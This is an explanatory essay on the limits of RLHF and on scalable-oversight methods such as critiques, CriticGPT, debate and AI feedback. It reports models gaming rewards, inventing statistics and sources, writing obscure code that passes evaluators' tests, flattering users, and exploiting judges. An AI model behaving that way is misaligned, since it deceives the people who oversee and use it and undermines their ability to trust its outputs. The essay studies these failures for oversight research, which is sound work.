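Even raters who see everything may give misleading labels if they are wrong about what the agent will be able to do after training. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a long road away from it. A rater who assumes that the car will drive perfectly prefers the short road. If the trained car drives imperfectly, following her preference could send it over the edge. A rater who underestimates the car would make it take the long road needlessly.

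The researchers proved a limit on the damage in a simple setting, where raters compare single steps without random mistakes and the agent follows every preference. If a rater misjudges the value of one action by δ, the agent's expected total reward falls by at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 0.9, a misjudgement of 1 point can lower that total by up to 10 points.

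They also simulated an agent crossing a grid with cliffs. When half of its moves were random, it scored −7.4 on average if the simulated rater knew this, and −8.5 if the rater assumed the agent had perfect control. At three of the four noise levels, the agent did best when the rater knew how often its moves were random. At the other level, 10% random moves, it did better when the rater assumed perfect control.

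To see whether real people behave this way, they asked participants to compare pairs of videos of a simulated self-driving car. In each pair, the car drove faster in one video and more cautiously in the other, both legally. Beforehand, one group had watched the car drive well, another had watched it crash, and a control group had watched neither. The final analysis included 46 people in each group.

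People who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more than people who had seen good driving (p = 0.015), but the effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the control group. The researchers also used only answers that participants had marked as extremely confident. The study shows that beliefs about an agent can shift people's labels, but not how much they distort ordinary labelling. Any distortion could easily be systematic, because raters on the same project often see the same demonstrations and read the same news about AI.

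Dandekar and colleagues suggest showing raters what the current agent can do before they label, and repeating this as training goes on. The demonstrations would have to be representative, since showing only the agent's best moments would recreate the same problem.

### What pretraining adds

The argument about the two proofs applies to a learner that has only the ratings. A language model was also trained on a great deal of mathematics written by people who could have checked the step that the raters could not. It may already have learned to tell sound proofs from flawed ones, as the large models in the weak-to-strong experiments had learned much of what their supervisors were trying to teach. Rodriguez Dominguez counts human-written text as human supervision too, but the people who wrote it knew many things that a given group of raters does not.

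This knowledge is most useful when the ratings on difficult proofs are tied. Raters can check easier proofs, and there they reward soundness. A model that learns from those ratings to aim for soundness could apply the same standard to proofs the raters can't follow. But on the easier proofs, "write what is sound" and "write what convinces raters" lead to the same ratings, so these ratings can't determine which of the two the model learns.

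When raters prefer a flawed proof over a correct one, their ratings reward the model for ignoring what it knows, and more training makes this worse. The model's knowledge can't fix the problem unless the bad ratings are given less influence, and a pretrained model might be able to identify those ratings.

In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested whether training can correct for well-known errors of reasoning. In one problem, people read about Linda, a former philosophy student who cares about social justice. Most say she is more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. This is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The researchers built training data in which the biased answer was usually preferred, by default three times as often as the correct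 one. A language model then estimated how likely each choice was to reflect a bias, and training gave suspect choices less weight. These models chose the unbiased answer more often than models trained without this step.

The language model's estimates were not reliable enough to use alone. For some biases, it tended to mark the correct answer as the biased one. The researchers used 20 examples with known answers for each bias to find out when to reverse its estimates. Such examples are easy to find for probability puzzles but much harder to find for proofs that nobody on the project can check.

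## What happens when a model is trained hard on approval

When researchers trained models hard against a learned reward, quality rose to a peak and then fell while the reward kept rising. This overoptimisation can leave a model worse than it was before training. People who call raters a "cap" on a model usually picture it levelling off instead, once it reaches the limit of what raters can judge.

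### Summaries that raters stopped liking

Stiennon and colleagues tested this with their Reddit summaries. They trained several policies against an early version of their reward model, each with a different KL penalty, so some stayed close to the starting model and others moved far from it. Raters then compared each policy's summaries with the ones the posters had written.

Light training improved the summaries. With heavier training, the reward model predicted that raters would like them even more, but raters liked them less. Eventually its predictions became anti-correlated with the raters' preferences. One heavily trained policy had a KL divergence of 250, compared with 14 and 18 for the study's final policies.

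A reward model can be fairly accurate on ordinary summaries and still fail in this way. When raters improved a summary by making it shorter, other people preferred the new version 76% of the time, but the larger reward model preferred it only 63% of the time. This bias towards longer summaries causes a few wrong predictions on ordinary pairs, but a policy trained against the reward model can exploit it in every summary it writes.

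The researchers saw a similar pattern with ROUGE, an older measure that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one. When they picked the best of many summaries by ROUGE, quality peaked sooner and at a lower level than when they picked by reward model. ROUGE also became less accurate even when no model was trained to raise its ROUGE score. It matched raters' preferences about 57% of the time on summaries from models that only imitated people, but about 50% of the time, no better than chance, on summaries from a model trained on human feedback.

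### The shape of the curve

Tracing such a curve precisely with human raters would take very many labels, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a model in place of the raters. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT work and treated its scores as the truth. They used this "gold" model to compare 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on the results. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

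They optimised in two ways, by picking the best of n samples and by reinforcement learning. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score was approximately

- R = d(α − βd) for the best of n samples
- R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

The constants α and β depend on the reward model and its training data, and differ between the two methods. A higher α means a faster initial gain, and a higher β means an earlier decline. (This β is unrelated to the KL penalty.)

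Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.3 for best-of-n sampling. The gain is greatest at d = α/(2β), or about 1.67, which corresponds to picking the best of about 43 samples.

| Samples to pick from | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.80 |
| 43 | 1.67 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.66 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.16 |
| 180,000 | 3.33 | 0 |

With these numbers, the response that the proxy scores highest out of 180,000 is on average no better than one picked at random. Choosing from more than 180,000 would give a worse response on average.

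With best-of-n sampling, the gain disappears at exactly twice the distance of the peak. Under reinforcement learning, the peak comes at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain disappears about 2.7 times as far out. If α = 1 and β = 0.5, for example, the policy does best at d = 2.7 and is back to its starting quality at d = 7.4.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, then tested it on up to 60,000. That test makes the formula more convincing than one fitted to all the data afterwards. But the formulas only describe what happened in these experiments, and nobody has derived them from a theory of how reward models fail.

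### Why random errors are not enough

Noise in the reward can make training less effective without making the model worse. Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus independent random noise, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. Average quality then rises half as fast as the score, because the other half of any increase comes from noise. A response that scores 2 points above average is, on average, 1 point better in quality.

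The gold model's labels contained no random noise, because it always chose the response it scored higher, but the gold score still fell. Gao and colleagues think the main cause was that optimisation produced responses unlike those in the proxy's training data, and the proxy scored such responses less reliably.

Gao and colleagues give response length as an example. If longer answers are always better in the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is better at any length. That rule works for answers of, say, 50 to 300 words, but the policy can then write 2,000 words where 200 would have been better. They had seen policies do this in other experiments.

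Even if a large panel of raters averages out random errors in the labels, the reward model can be wrong about outputs none of them saw.

### What moves the peak

With more comparisons and larger proxy models, the policy's gold score rose further before it declined. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons did not.

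A larger policy did not exploit the proxy noticeably faster. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for a policy with 6 billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same. This is mildly reassuring, because a more capable model might have found the reward model's weaknesses sooner. But Gao and colleagues tested only two sizes, both tiny by current standards, and they warn that the curves may no longer hold for models capable of deliberately manipulating the reward.

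The KL penalty, the usual safeguard, kept the policy closer to its starting point, but the gold score at any given distance was no higher than without the penalty. Stopping training early would have had the same effect. The researchers caution that other training settings might give a different result.

Collecting new comparisons as the policy changes should help more. If we assume for simplicity that α and β stay constant, splitting the same total distance into k rounds, each with a newly trained reward model, adds βd log k to the final gold score. With β = 0.5, d = 2.7 and four rounds, the gain is about 1.9. The formula can't hold for an unlimited number of rounds, and Gao and colleagues did not test it.

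Overoptimisation also occurs in methods that don't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies direct preference optimisation and similar methods. The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods well, with GPT-4's judgements of the responses in place of the gold score. Correcting for length changed the results but did not prevent overoptimisation, and may have made it worse.

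*The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a fixed reward model becomes least reliable on the outputs the policy currently produces most often. The paper's method updates the reward model during training without new human labels.

### A perfect copy of an imperfect rater

These experiments concern the gap between the reward model and the rater. Gao and colleagues could not study a second gap, between the rater and the truth, because they defined the gold model's scores as the truth. They name this as the main limitation of their work and give the example of raters who choose an output that only appears to match what they want.

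More labels and a larger reward model can narrow the first gap without changing the second. Suppose a model answers history questions in three ways, and the reward model reproduces the raters' scores exactly.

| Kind of answer | Share before training | True value | Raters' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 80% | 0 | 0 |
| Accurate | 19% | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong, with an invented source | 1% | −1 | 3 |

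Here β is once again the weight on the KL penalty. Lowering it changes the best policy as follows:

| β | Accurate answers | Invented sources | Average true value | Average raters' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19% | 1% | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 38% | 3% | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 58% | 8% | 1.08 | 1.42 |
| 0.7 | 68% | 15% | 1.22 | 1.82 |
| 0.5 | 68% | 27% | 1.10 | 2.16 |
| 0.25 | 26% | 74% | −0.23 | 2.74 |

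True quality peaks when β is about 0.7. At first, training mostly replaces vague answers with accurate ones, which raises both rater approval and true quality. Once few vague answers remain, answers with invented sources start to replace the accurate ones. At β = 0.25, the model is worse than before training, though raters think it is far better.

Invented sources work well in this example because, as *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) explains, people can't tell whether an answer is sourced or only looks sourced unless they check. Checking takes a lot of effort, so raters tend to skip it when labelling preferences.

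If raters had scored the accurate answers and the invented sources equally, average quality would have levelled off near 1.85 instead of falling. So quality can plateau when raters can't tell the best outputs apart.

### Teachers, students and wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tried to measure the second gap with real people. They chose two tasks with known correct answers, so they could compare people's approval of an answer with whether it was correct.

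In one task, Llama 2 7B answered questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens from the QuALITY dataset. For each question, it chose between two answers and wrote an argument for its choice. In the other task, DeepSeek-Coder 7B wrote Python programs for problems from the APPS dataset. Each problem had 34 tests on average, and a program counted as correct if it passed all of them. Both models have about 7 billion parameters.

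The researchers trained the question-answering model separately against two reward models. One had learned from people's judgements of arguments about similar passages, and the other from general preferences on Chatbot Arena. For programs, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. Evaluators in a pilot study had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests. This reward imitates a hurried rater, but software computed it, so the programming experiment is RLHF only in a loose sense.

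Evaluators then judged outputs from before and after reinforcement learning, without knowing which were which. Thirty-five native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, judged the answers to the questions and had three minutes for each. Ten students with experience in Python judged the programs, with ten minutes for each and the option to run the code. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

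| Experiment | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The study's abstract reports that the share of wrong outputs evaluators accepted rose by 24.1% on QuALITY and 18.3% on APPS, meaning percentage points. The relative increase was about 60% in each case. With the task-specific reward, evaluators ended up wrong more often than chance.

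The evaluators used the full three minutes on questions both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so the rise in mistakes was not due to less effort. The rise was also widespread, with between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the experiment, making more mistakes after the model was trained.

Wen and colleagues also trained models using rewards based on the correct answers. These models gave more correct outputs, and evaluators' acceptance of wrong ones rose much less. So faults in the original rewards seem to have contributed to the problem, and reinforcement learning alone did not make the models misleading.

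The trained models made wrong answers look correct in several ways. On one question about open-access journals, the model supported its wrong answer with invented statistics, and an evaluator cited them as the reason for agreeing. The trained models' arguments for wrong answers were also more consistent than those of the earlier model, which sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other.

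The programs became harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more complicated control flow, so evaluators relied more on their own simple tests. One program from the trained model passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 27% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

A developer might not notice such a change. A method that reads a model's internal values had almost perfectly detected bad programs from a model deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than guessing on the models from this study. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* treats that kind of failure as a detector not carrying over to a new task, so the models might still contain some other sign that their answers are wrong.

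### How far the result can be trusted

A December 2025 paper by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the study's code and concluded that major bugs might explain much of the result. They say the bugs made the training unrealistic and very easy to exploit. When they fixed the bugs in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims.

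The model may not have seen the passage during training, because the study's description of its data lists only the question and the answer options as input. Without the passage, the model could do little to improve its answers, so it would have to earn more reward through its arguments. But the description may be incomplete, since the study also reports arguments that quote real parts of the passage.

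Evaluators accepted 65% of one model's wrong answers, whatever made it so persuasive. This is good evidence that approval can diverge widely from truth, but much weaker evidence that ordinary RLHF would produce such a model or an effect this large.

The time limit makes the question-answering result hard to generalise. A passage of 5,000 tokens is roughly 3,700 words, which takes most people about a quarter of an hour to read. In three minutes, evaluators could search for a few relevant lines but otherwise had to rely on the argument. A rater with an hour would presumably catch more invented evidence. But much real feedback is hastier. Wen and colleagues note that public comparison sites collect it from anonymous, untrained users who may spend about a minute on each judgement.

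The people who supplied the judgements for the task-specific reward model had no time limit, but the policy trained on it still misled evaluators badly. The reward model may not have fully captured their careful judgements, or the policy may have found weaknesses that only the hurried evaluators shared. The experiment can't show how much each of these contributed.

The models were also small and very weak by current standards. A stronger model could earn more approval by giving correct answers, so it would have less to gain from misleading ones on the same questions. But developers use stronger models for harder work, where raters have more trouble spotting errors. So the effect could be smaller or larger in current models.

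Chandna and colleagues do not dispute that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. They acknowledge that this has already happened in commercial systems that learned from their users' feedback.

### When users reward flattery

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear, for example by praising a poor plan or dropping a correct answer when the user objects. A model can do this without inventing evidence, and often without saying anything false. Earlier studies that Wen and colleagues cite found that people more readily approve flawed answers that are assertive, long or sycophantic, so a reward model can learn to favor all three traits from ordinary comparisons.

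The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update in April 2025 and withdrew it within days because it was too flattering and agreeable. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before release, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the new version's behaviour was slightly off, but users who tried it in tests seemed to like it. OpenAI gave more weight to the users, and had no specific test for sycophancy that might have settled the matter. Overoptimisation against a rater is hard for developers to see because the measure that goes wrong during training is also the one they use to check the result.

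Users often give a thumbs-up before they know how the advice turned out. Someone who asks whether to leave a job to start a business enjoys the encouragement today and finds out a year later whether it was good advice.

*Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) raises the further worry that correcting a model repeatedly may backfire. Many safety methods rely on such corrections, but they may worsen the problem they are meant to solve if each round of feedback pushes the model towards agreement. This depends on what people reward. A rater who marks down empty praise pushes the model away from agreement, even if she is no more intelligent than a rater who enjoys it.

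The appeal of flattery may also depend on whose work the model is discussing. Someone who asks about their own business plan has much more reason to prefer a flattering reply than a contractor comparing two replies about a stranger's plan. Contractors have their own weaknesses, but a developer who replaces their judgements with users' ratings gives more influence to the people flattery is most likely to sway.

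## Helping the rater, or replacing the rater with a model

If a model can't improve in ways its raters fail to recognise, a developer can try to help them recognise more. Raters could get a list of possible flaws, follow a debate between two models, or see what happened to someone who acted on the answer. The developer could also replace the raters with a model. Any of these can raise the judgement limit if it supplies something the raters lacked, such as a fact, a counterexample or a full reading of a 50-page document. A model that only reproduces the raters' preferences lowers the cost of labels but doesn't raise the limit.

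### A list of possible flaws

A critique is a short note pointing out a flaw in an answer. It helps a rater if the flaw is hard to find but easy to confirm. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained a language model to write critiques of summaries. In one example, a summary sets a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique adds that the kingdom is in a video game. A reader who missed the story's mention of Minecraft can check it in seconds.

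The researchers asked people to list every flaw they could find in summaries of long passages, with no time limit. Those who also saw eight critiques from the model listed about 50% more flaws. To check whether people were accepting flaws the model had invented, the researchers included some summaries in which the writer had planted a flaw and tried to hide it. People found 27% of the planted flaws on their own and 45% with the critiques. The summary writers judged 71% of the flaws listed with critiques to be valid, compared with 73% of those listed without them, so the extra flaws were mostly real.

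More than half of the planted flaws still went unnoticed. The model may have been able to detect more flaws than its critiques mentioned. Saunders and colleagues used it to choose the best of several summaries, either by its yes-or-no estimate of whether a summary was flawed or by the critiques it wrote. The estimates led to better choices, and this gap did not shrink in larger models. But an estimate alone is of little use to a rater because it gives them nothing to check.

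Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticize, yet their ability to criticize their own summaries improved faster. This is encouraging, but the models had learned by imitating human examples. Saunders and colleagues did not know whether the trend would hold under reinforcement learning, which could teach a model to produce flaws that are harder to explain.

### CriticGPT

OpenAI then tried critiques on computer code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) used RLHF to train CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to criticise programs written by ChatGPT. Contractors inserted a subtle bug into a program and described it, then rated several critiques of the altered program. Because they knew where the bug was, they could easily tell which critiques had found it.

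One program was supposed to open only files inside a folder called "/safedir", so it checked whether the file's path began with those characters. CriticGPT pointed out that a folder with a similar name, such as "/safedir2", would also pass the check, which an attacker could exploit. A reviewer who reads this comment can confirm the bug almost immediately, though many would have overlooked it without the comment.

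The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, spent around 50 minutes on each program and could run the code. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT, when asked for a critique, both caught many more of the inserted bugs than the reviewers did. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to the humans writing shorter reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge of particular software libraries, and then to the difficulty of the bugs. They expect that some programmers could beat the models, but the reviewers in this study were the kind of contractors OpenAI was using to train ChatGPT.

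| Reviewer | Coverage of serious problems | Invented bugs and nitpicks |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor alone | Lowest | Fewest |
| CriticGPT alone | Much higher | Most |
| Contractor starting from CriticGPT's critique | About as high as CriticGPT alone | In between |

When contractors worked from CriticGPT's draft, they often deleted comments but less often added their own. Their main contribution was to remove false alarms.

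CriticGPT also found problems that raters had missed in ChatGPT's real training data, mostly in tasks other than coding. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on answers that one rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer alongside the critique, and in 24% of these cases decided that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second rater looked at "flawless" answers without critiques, only 6% got a similarly poor rating. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the 24% comes only from answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem. Some reviewers may also have accepted problems that weren't real.

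A critic that makes more claims catches more bugs but also reports more bugs that don't exist. OpenAI could adjust this balance but did not know which setting would produce the best training data, because testing each one would have required a separate RLHF run. The researchers also did not train a policy on labels made with CriticGPT's help. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better policy, but acknowledged that it might not, because a critic can introduce consistent biases of its own. If it regularly calls a safe library unsafe, every rater who trusts it will make the same mistake, whereas the mistakes they made without it might have varied.

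### Choosing the better program

RLHF needs raters to prefer the better output, which is a different task from listing flaws. McAleese and colleagues tested whether critiques help raters choose the better output, using difficult competition programming problems. They showed contractors two solutions, one that passed all the tests and one that failed, with critiques of both. The contractors had 20 minutes to choose and could not run the code. They chose slightly better with critiques than without, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Leike (2024), the team's former head, called the result "a resounding 'maybe'" in the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

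The researchers suspect that the critic had too little computation. ChatGPT had needed many attempts to produce one passing solution to these problems, while the critic got only one attempt at each critique. Finding the flaw in a nearly correct solution may take about as much insight as solving the problem.

By late 2025 OpenAI had a much stronger code reviewer, trained as part of its Codex coding models. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, report that it reads the whole codebase, runs programs, and reviews every proposed code change at OpenAI. Programmers change their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. For changes written entirely by Codex, the figure is 46%. These figures measure how often people find a comment worth acting on, not how many bugs the reviewer misses.

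Its developers accepted some missed bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms. They value a comment as

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a correct comment saves an hour, any comment takes five minutes to check, and a false alarm wastes another ten. If half of the comments are correct, the average comment saves 20 minutes. If only a fifth are correct, the average comment wastes a minute. In training, by contrast, developers would rather catch as many mistakes as possible, even if the checker raises more false alarms.

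The same underlying model writes and reviews the code, so a misunderstanding could affect both the code and the review. Running the code helps because the result doesn't depend on the model's judgment. The result also gives the reviewer information that neither the model nor a human reader had.

### Answers that are easier to check

A developer can also train the model to write answers that people can check, without helping or replacing the rater. Leike describes an experiment with school mathematics problems in which researchers trained one model to write correct solutions, another to write wrong solutions that looked correct, and a small third model to tell them apart. The first two models earned reward for convincing the small model that their solutions were correct.

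People then judged solutions with a limit of 45 seconds each. As this training went on, they became faster and more accurate. When the researchers trained a model only to get the right answer, people became less accurate at judging its solutions. But the model trained to be checkable solved fewer problems than it could have. Leike suggests letting a model think privately before writing the readable solution, which his team had not tried.

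### Two models argue

In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two models defend different answers and a judge picks the winner. A single model can mislead the judge by leaving out facts that weaken its answer, but an opposing model has a reason to bring them up. The proposal depends on the truth being easier to defend than a falsehood against an equally capable opponent.

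*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this on questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters had read the story, but the judge had not. Each debater defended one of two answers, and software marked the quotations that really appeared in the text. For comparison, a single adviser argued for one answer while the judge asked questions.

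| Help for the judge | Human judges correct | Model judges correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| Single adviser | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

The single adviser had to defend the wrong answer half the time, which makes it a rather weak point of comparison. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on how people supervise AI, this arrangement can lead judges to trust the machine too much. An adviser free to argue for the answer it believed would probably have done better.

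Khan and colleagues had the models write up to 16 versions of an argument and used the one that another model found most convincing. This made judges less accurate when they heard from a single adviser. Surprisingly, it made them more accurate when they heard a debate, because the selection helped the debater with the right answer more than the one with the wrong answer. So optimising for a judge's approval doesn't always make the judge more likely to approve wrong answers. But selecting among drafts is a much weaker form of optimisation than reinforcement learning.

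The judges' main handicap was that they had not read the story, and the debaters supplied the relevant passages. A model judge was right 92.5% of the time when it could read the whole text, compared with 76% through debate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), judges of claims about COVID-19 also could not see the scientific articles that the debaters cited, so they had to rely on the arguments alone.

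### When the judge has already seen the evidence

Raters in RLHF can usually see the whole answer but may still not know whether it is right. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied this case in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, using programming problems and visual logic puzzles whose answers a program could check. One model proposed an answer and argued for it, and a critic agreed or disagreed. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. The table compares the weaker model's macro-F1 score with and without the critic. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to correct and incorrect answers.

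| Proposer and critic | Judge | Problems the judge can solve itself | Change in score with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 65% (code) | +7 to +14 points, depending on the prompt |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 13% (logic) | +14 points |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 29% (logic) | +16 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 59% (code) | +1 point, not significant |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 52% (code) | No change |

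The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims. In the two pairings that gained nothing, the critic was no better than the judge. The judge also checked the answer much less often when given a critique, and instead summarised the critic's opinion. With only five pairings, Elasky and colleagues can't separate the effect of these conditions from that of general ability, because the pairings that gained were also the most capable.

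Most of the benefit came from rejecting wrong answers. In the successful pairings, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. This helps training more than accepting more right answers would, because accepting a wrong answer reinforces it, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. A single independent critique produced nearly all of the improvement, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so the process was closer to CriticGPT than to a debate.

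The most recent evidence with human judges is positive but modest. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people across five experiments to judge claims about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. About half started with a false belief about the general topic. After participants read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. A single adviser made no significant difference.

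The debate corrected many false beliefs, but an accuracy of 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The paper also reports that the benefit carried over to related claims, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the p-value for that rise is 1.0, so it's no evidence of a real effect. Groups did better, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3% when several people voted with different weights.

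Results for model judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance. Larger panels of models did not help significantly. In panels made up of copies of one model, outnumbered judges switched to the majority's answer more often when they had been right than when they had been wrong. The opposite happened in panels of different models. This is a good reason not to treat copies of one model as independent judges.

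The debaters in these experiments were not trained to win, but Carro and colleagues describe two 2026 studies in which debaters were. Wells and colleagues rewarded debaters for convincing a weaker model that acted as judge, which improved the debaters' mathematical reasoning but also taught them to exploit the judge. Kenton and colleagues found that models trained with debate exploited flaws in the reward less than models trained with ordinary feedback from a model.

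### Flaws that nobody can locate

Debate can fail when an argument contains an error that neither debater can find, and more capable debaters may not solve this problem. Suppose one debater argues in 200 steps that a bridge design is safe, and one step is wrong. The other debater has good reason to think the conclusion is false but can't find the bad step, and even the debater who wrote the argument may not know where it is. The judge has time to check only one step, and if she picks it at random, she has a 1 in 200 chance of finding the error.

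Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. If the judge rejected every long argument she can't check, she would also reject sound ones, including the argument for a bridge that really is safe. Being honest doesn't help the second debater here, because a dishonest debater could just as easily say "there must be a mistake somewhere" about a sound argument.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a form of debate in 2025 that is meant to reduce the problem, but their work is theoretical. The experiments with human judges provide little evidence about it because the arguments were too short. Khan and colleagues limited debaters to 150 words a round for three rounds, and Carro and colleagues to 100. A long proof or a large program has many more places where an error could go unnoticed.

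### Judging with hindsight

Raters can also judge better if they know what an answer led to, as the club player did when he rated finished games. Waiting for real consequences is slow, so a 2025 proposal called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS) has a model simulate them. The rater reads the answer and a plausible account of what happened next before giving a rating.

Suppose a shopper asks whether a laptop can run a particular program, and the assistant doesn't have the information to answer. If it says yes, the shopper is pleased and rates it 9 out of 10. If it says that it can't tell, it gets 6. Training on these ratings teaches the assistant to say yes. But suppose only half of such laptops can run the program, and shoppers rate the assistant after trying it. Those who were told yes still give a 9 if the program runs, but give a 1 if it doesn't, for an average of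 5. If the honest answer still gets 6, it now has the higher rating.

A simulation has the same effect if its probabilities are roughly accurate. If the simulator estimates that 90% of these laptops can run the program, the confident answer averages 8.2 and again scores higher. In this example, it does so whenever the estimate is above 62.5%. So a simulator that makes the same mistakes as the assistant will reward them, and a policy trained against it could learn which consequences the simulator fails to predict.

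A simulator could be useful even if it has no information the rater lacks. A rater who spends ten seconds on an answer about laptops may never consider what happens if it is wrong, though she could easily work it out. Simulating the consequences draws her attention to something she already knows how to judge. A simulation can't reveal a drug's unknown side effect, however, because only real patients can supply that information.

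The real consequences of code show up fairly quickly. Trębacz and colleagues report that after OpenAI introduced its reviewer, fewer accepted changes later needed a bug fix. Other things may have changed in the same period, but this is evidence about what happened to the code, whereas the 52.7% figure reflects what engineers thought of the comments.

### Replacing the rater

A model can also do the rater's whole job, an approach called reinforcement learning from AI feedback. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, from 2022, people still choose the criterion by writing a list of principles, but a model uses those principles to decide which of two outputs is better.

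Rubrics give the grading model more detailed instructions. An expert writes marking criteria for a question, and the model applies them to each answer, as in HealthBench, where physicians wrote the criteria. This can bring in knowledge that ordinary contractors lack, and an hour of a cardiologist's work can guide the marking of thousands of answers.

But an expert writing a rubric can only include what she thinks of in advance. Suppose a rubric gives 5 points for the right dose, 3 for a warning about alcohol and 2 for advice to see a doctor. An answer that does all three but also recommends a dangerous herbal remedy scores 10 out of 10, because the rubric has no penalty for it. A physician reading the answer would notice the danger at once, but training a policy on the rubric would not teach it to leave the remedy out.

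Even without a rubric, a model judge can draw on knowledge that the raters lacked, because it was trained on far more text than any contractor has read. Fatigue doesn't affect it on long documents either. Whether it uses its extra knowledge depends on how it was trained. If its developers reward it for predicting raters' choices, it learns to ignore flaws that raters never notice. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this field, warns that correlated errors become more likely as feedback relies less on independent evidence.

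### Better than its teachers, with the same blind spot

A model judge can be more accurate than every person who trained it and still repeat the mistakes most of them make. The raters in the earlier example were each right 70% of the time, but a fifth of the cases misled most of them. A judge that learns to give the majority's answer is right 80% of the time, more often than any of the raters. But it is wrong on all of the misleading cases, where the raters were still right 30% of the time.

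The usual check, which compares agreement rates, would not reveal this. Two of these raters agree with each other 66% of the time, while the judge agrees with a typical rater 78% of the time. The judge is a better rater than the people on average, as a developer might conclude from these figures, but a policy trained against it would still learn to produce the misleading answers.

Wang and colleagues state that a reward model trained on another model's labels can't become better than the model that supplied them. That is too strong as a general rule, because students in the weak-to-strong experiments surpassed their supervisors. A reward model could do the same, though it would probably still inherit the labeling model's mistakes when they follow a simple pattern.

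### Models that reward themselves

A self-rewarding model writes answers, judges them itself and trains on those judgments. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan et al., 2024) introduced the idea, arguing that superhuman agents will need superhuman feedback and that reward models trained on human preferences may be limited to human-level performance. In the paper's experiments, the model got better at both following instructions and judging answers over several rounds of training.

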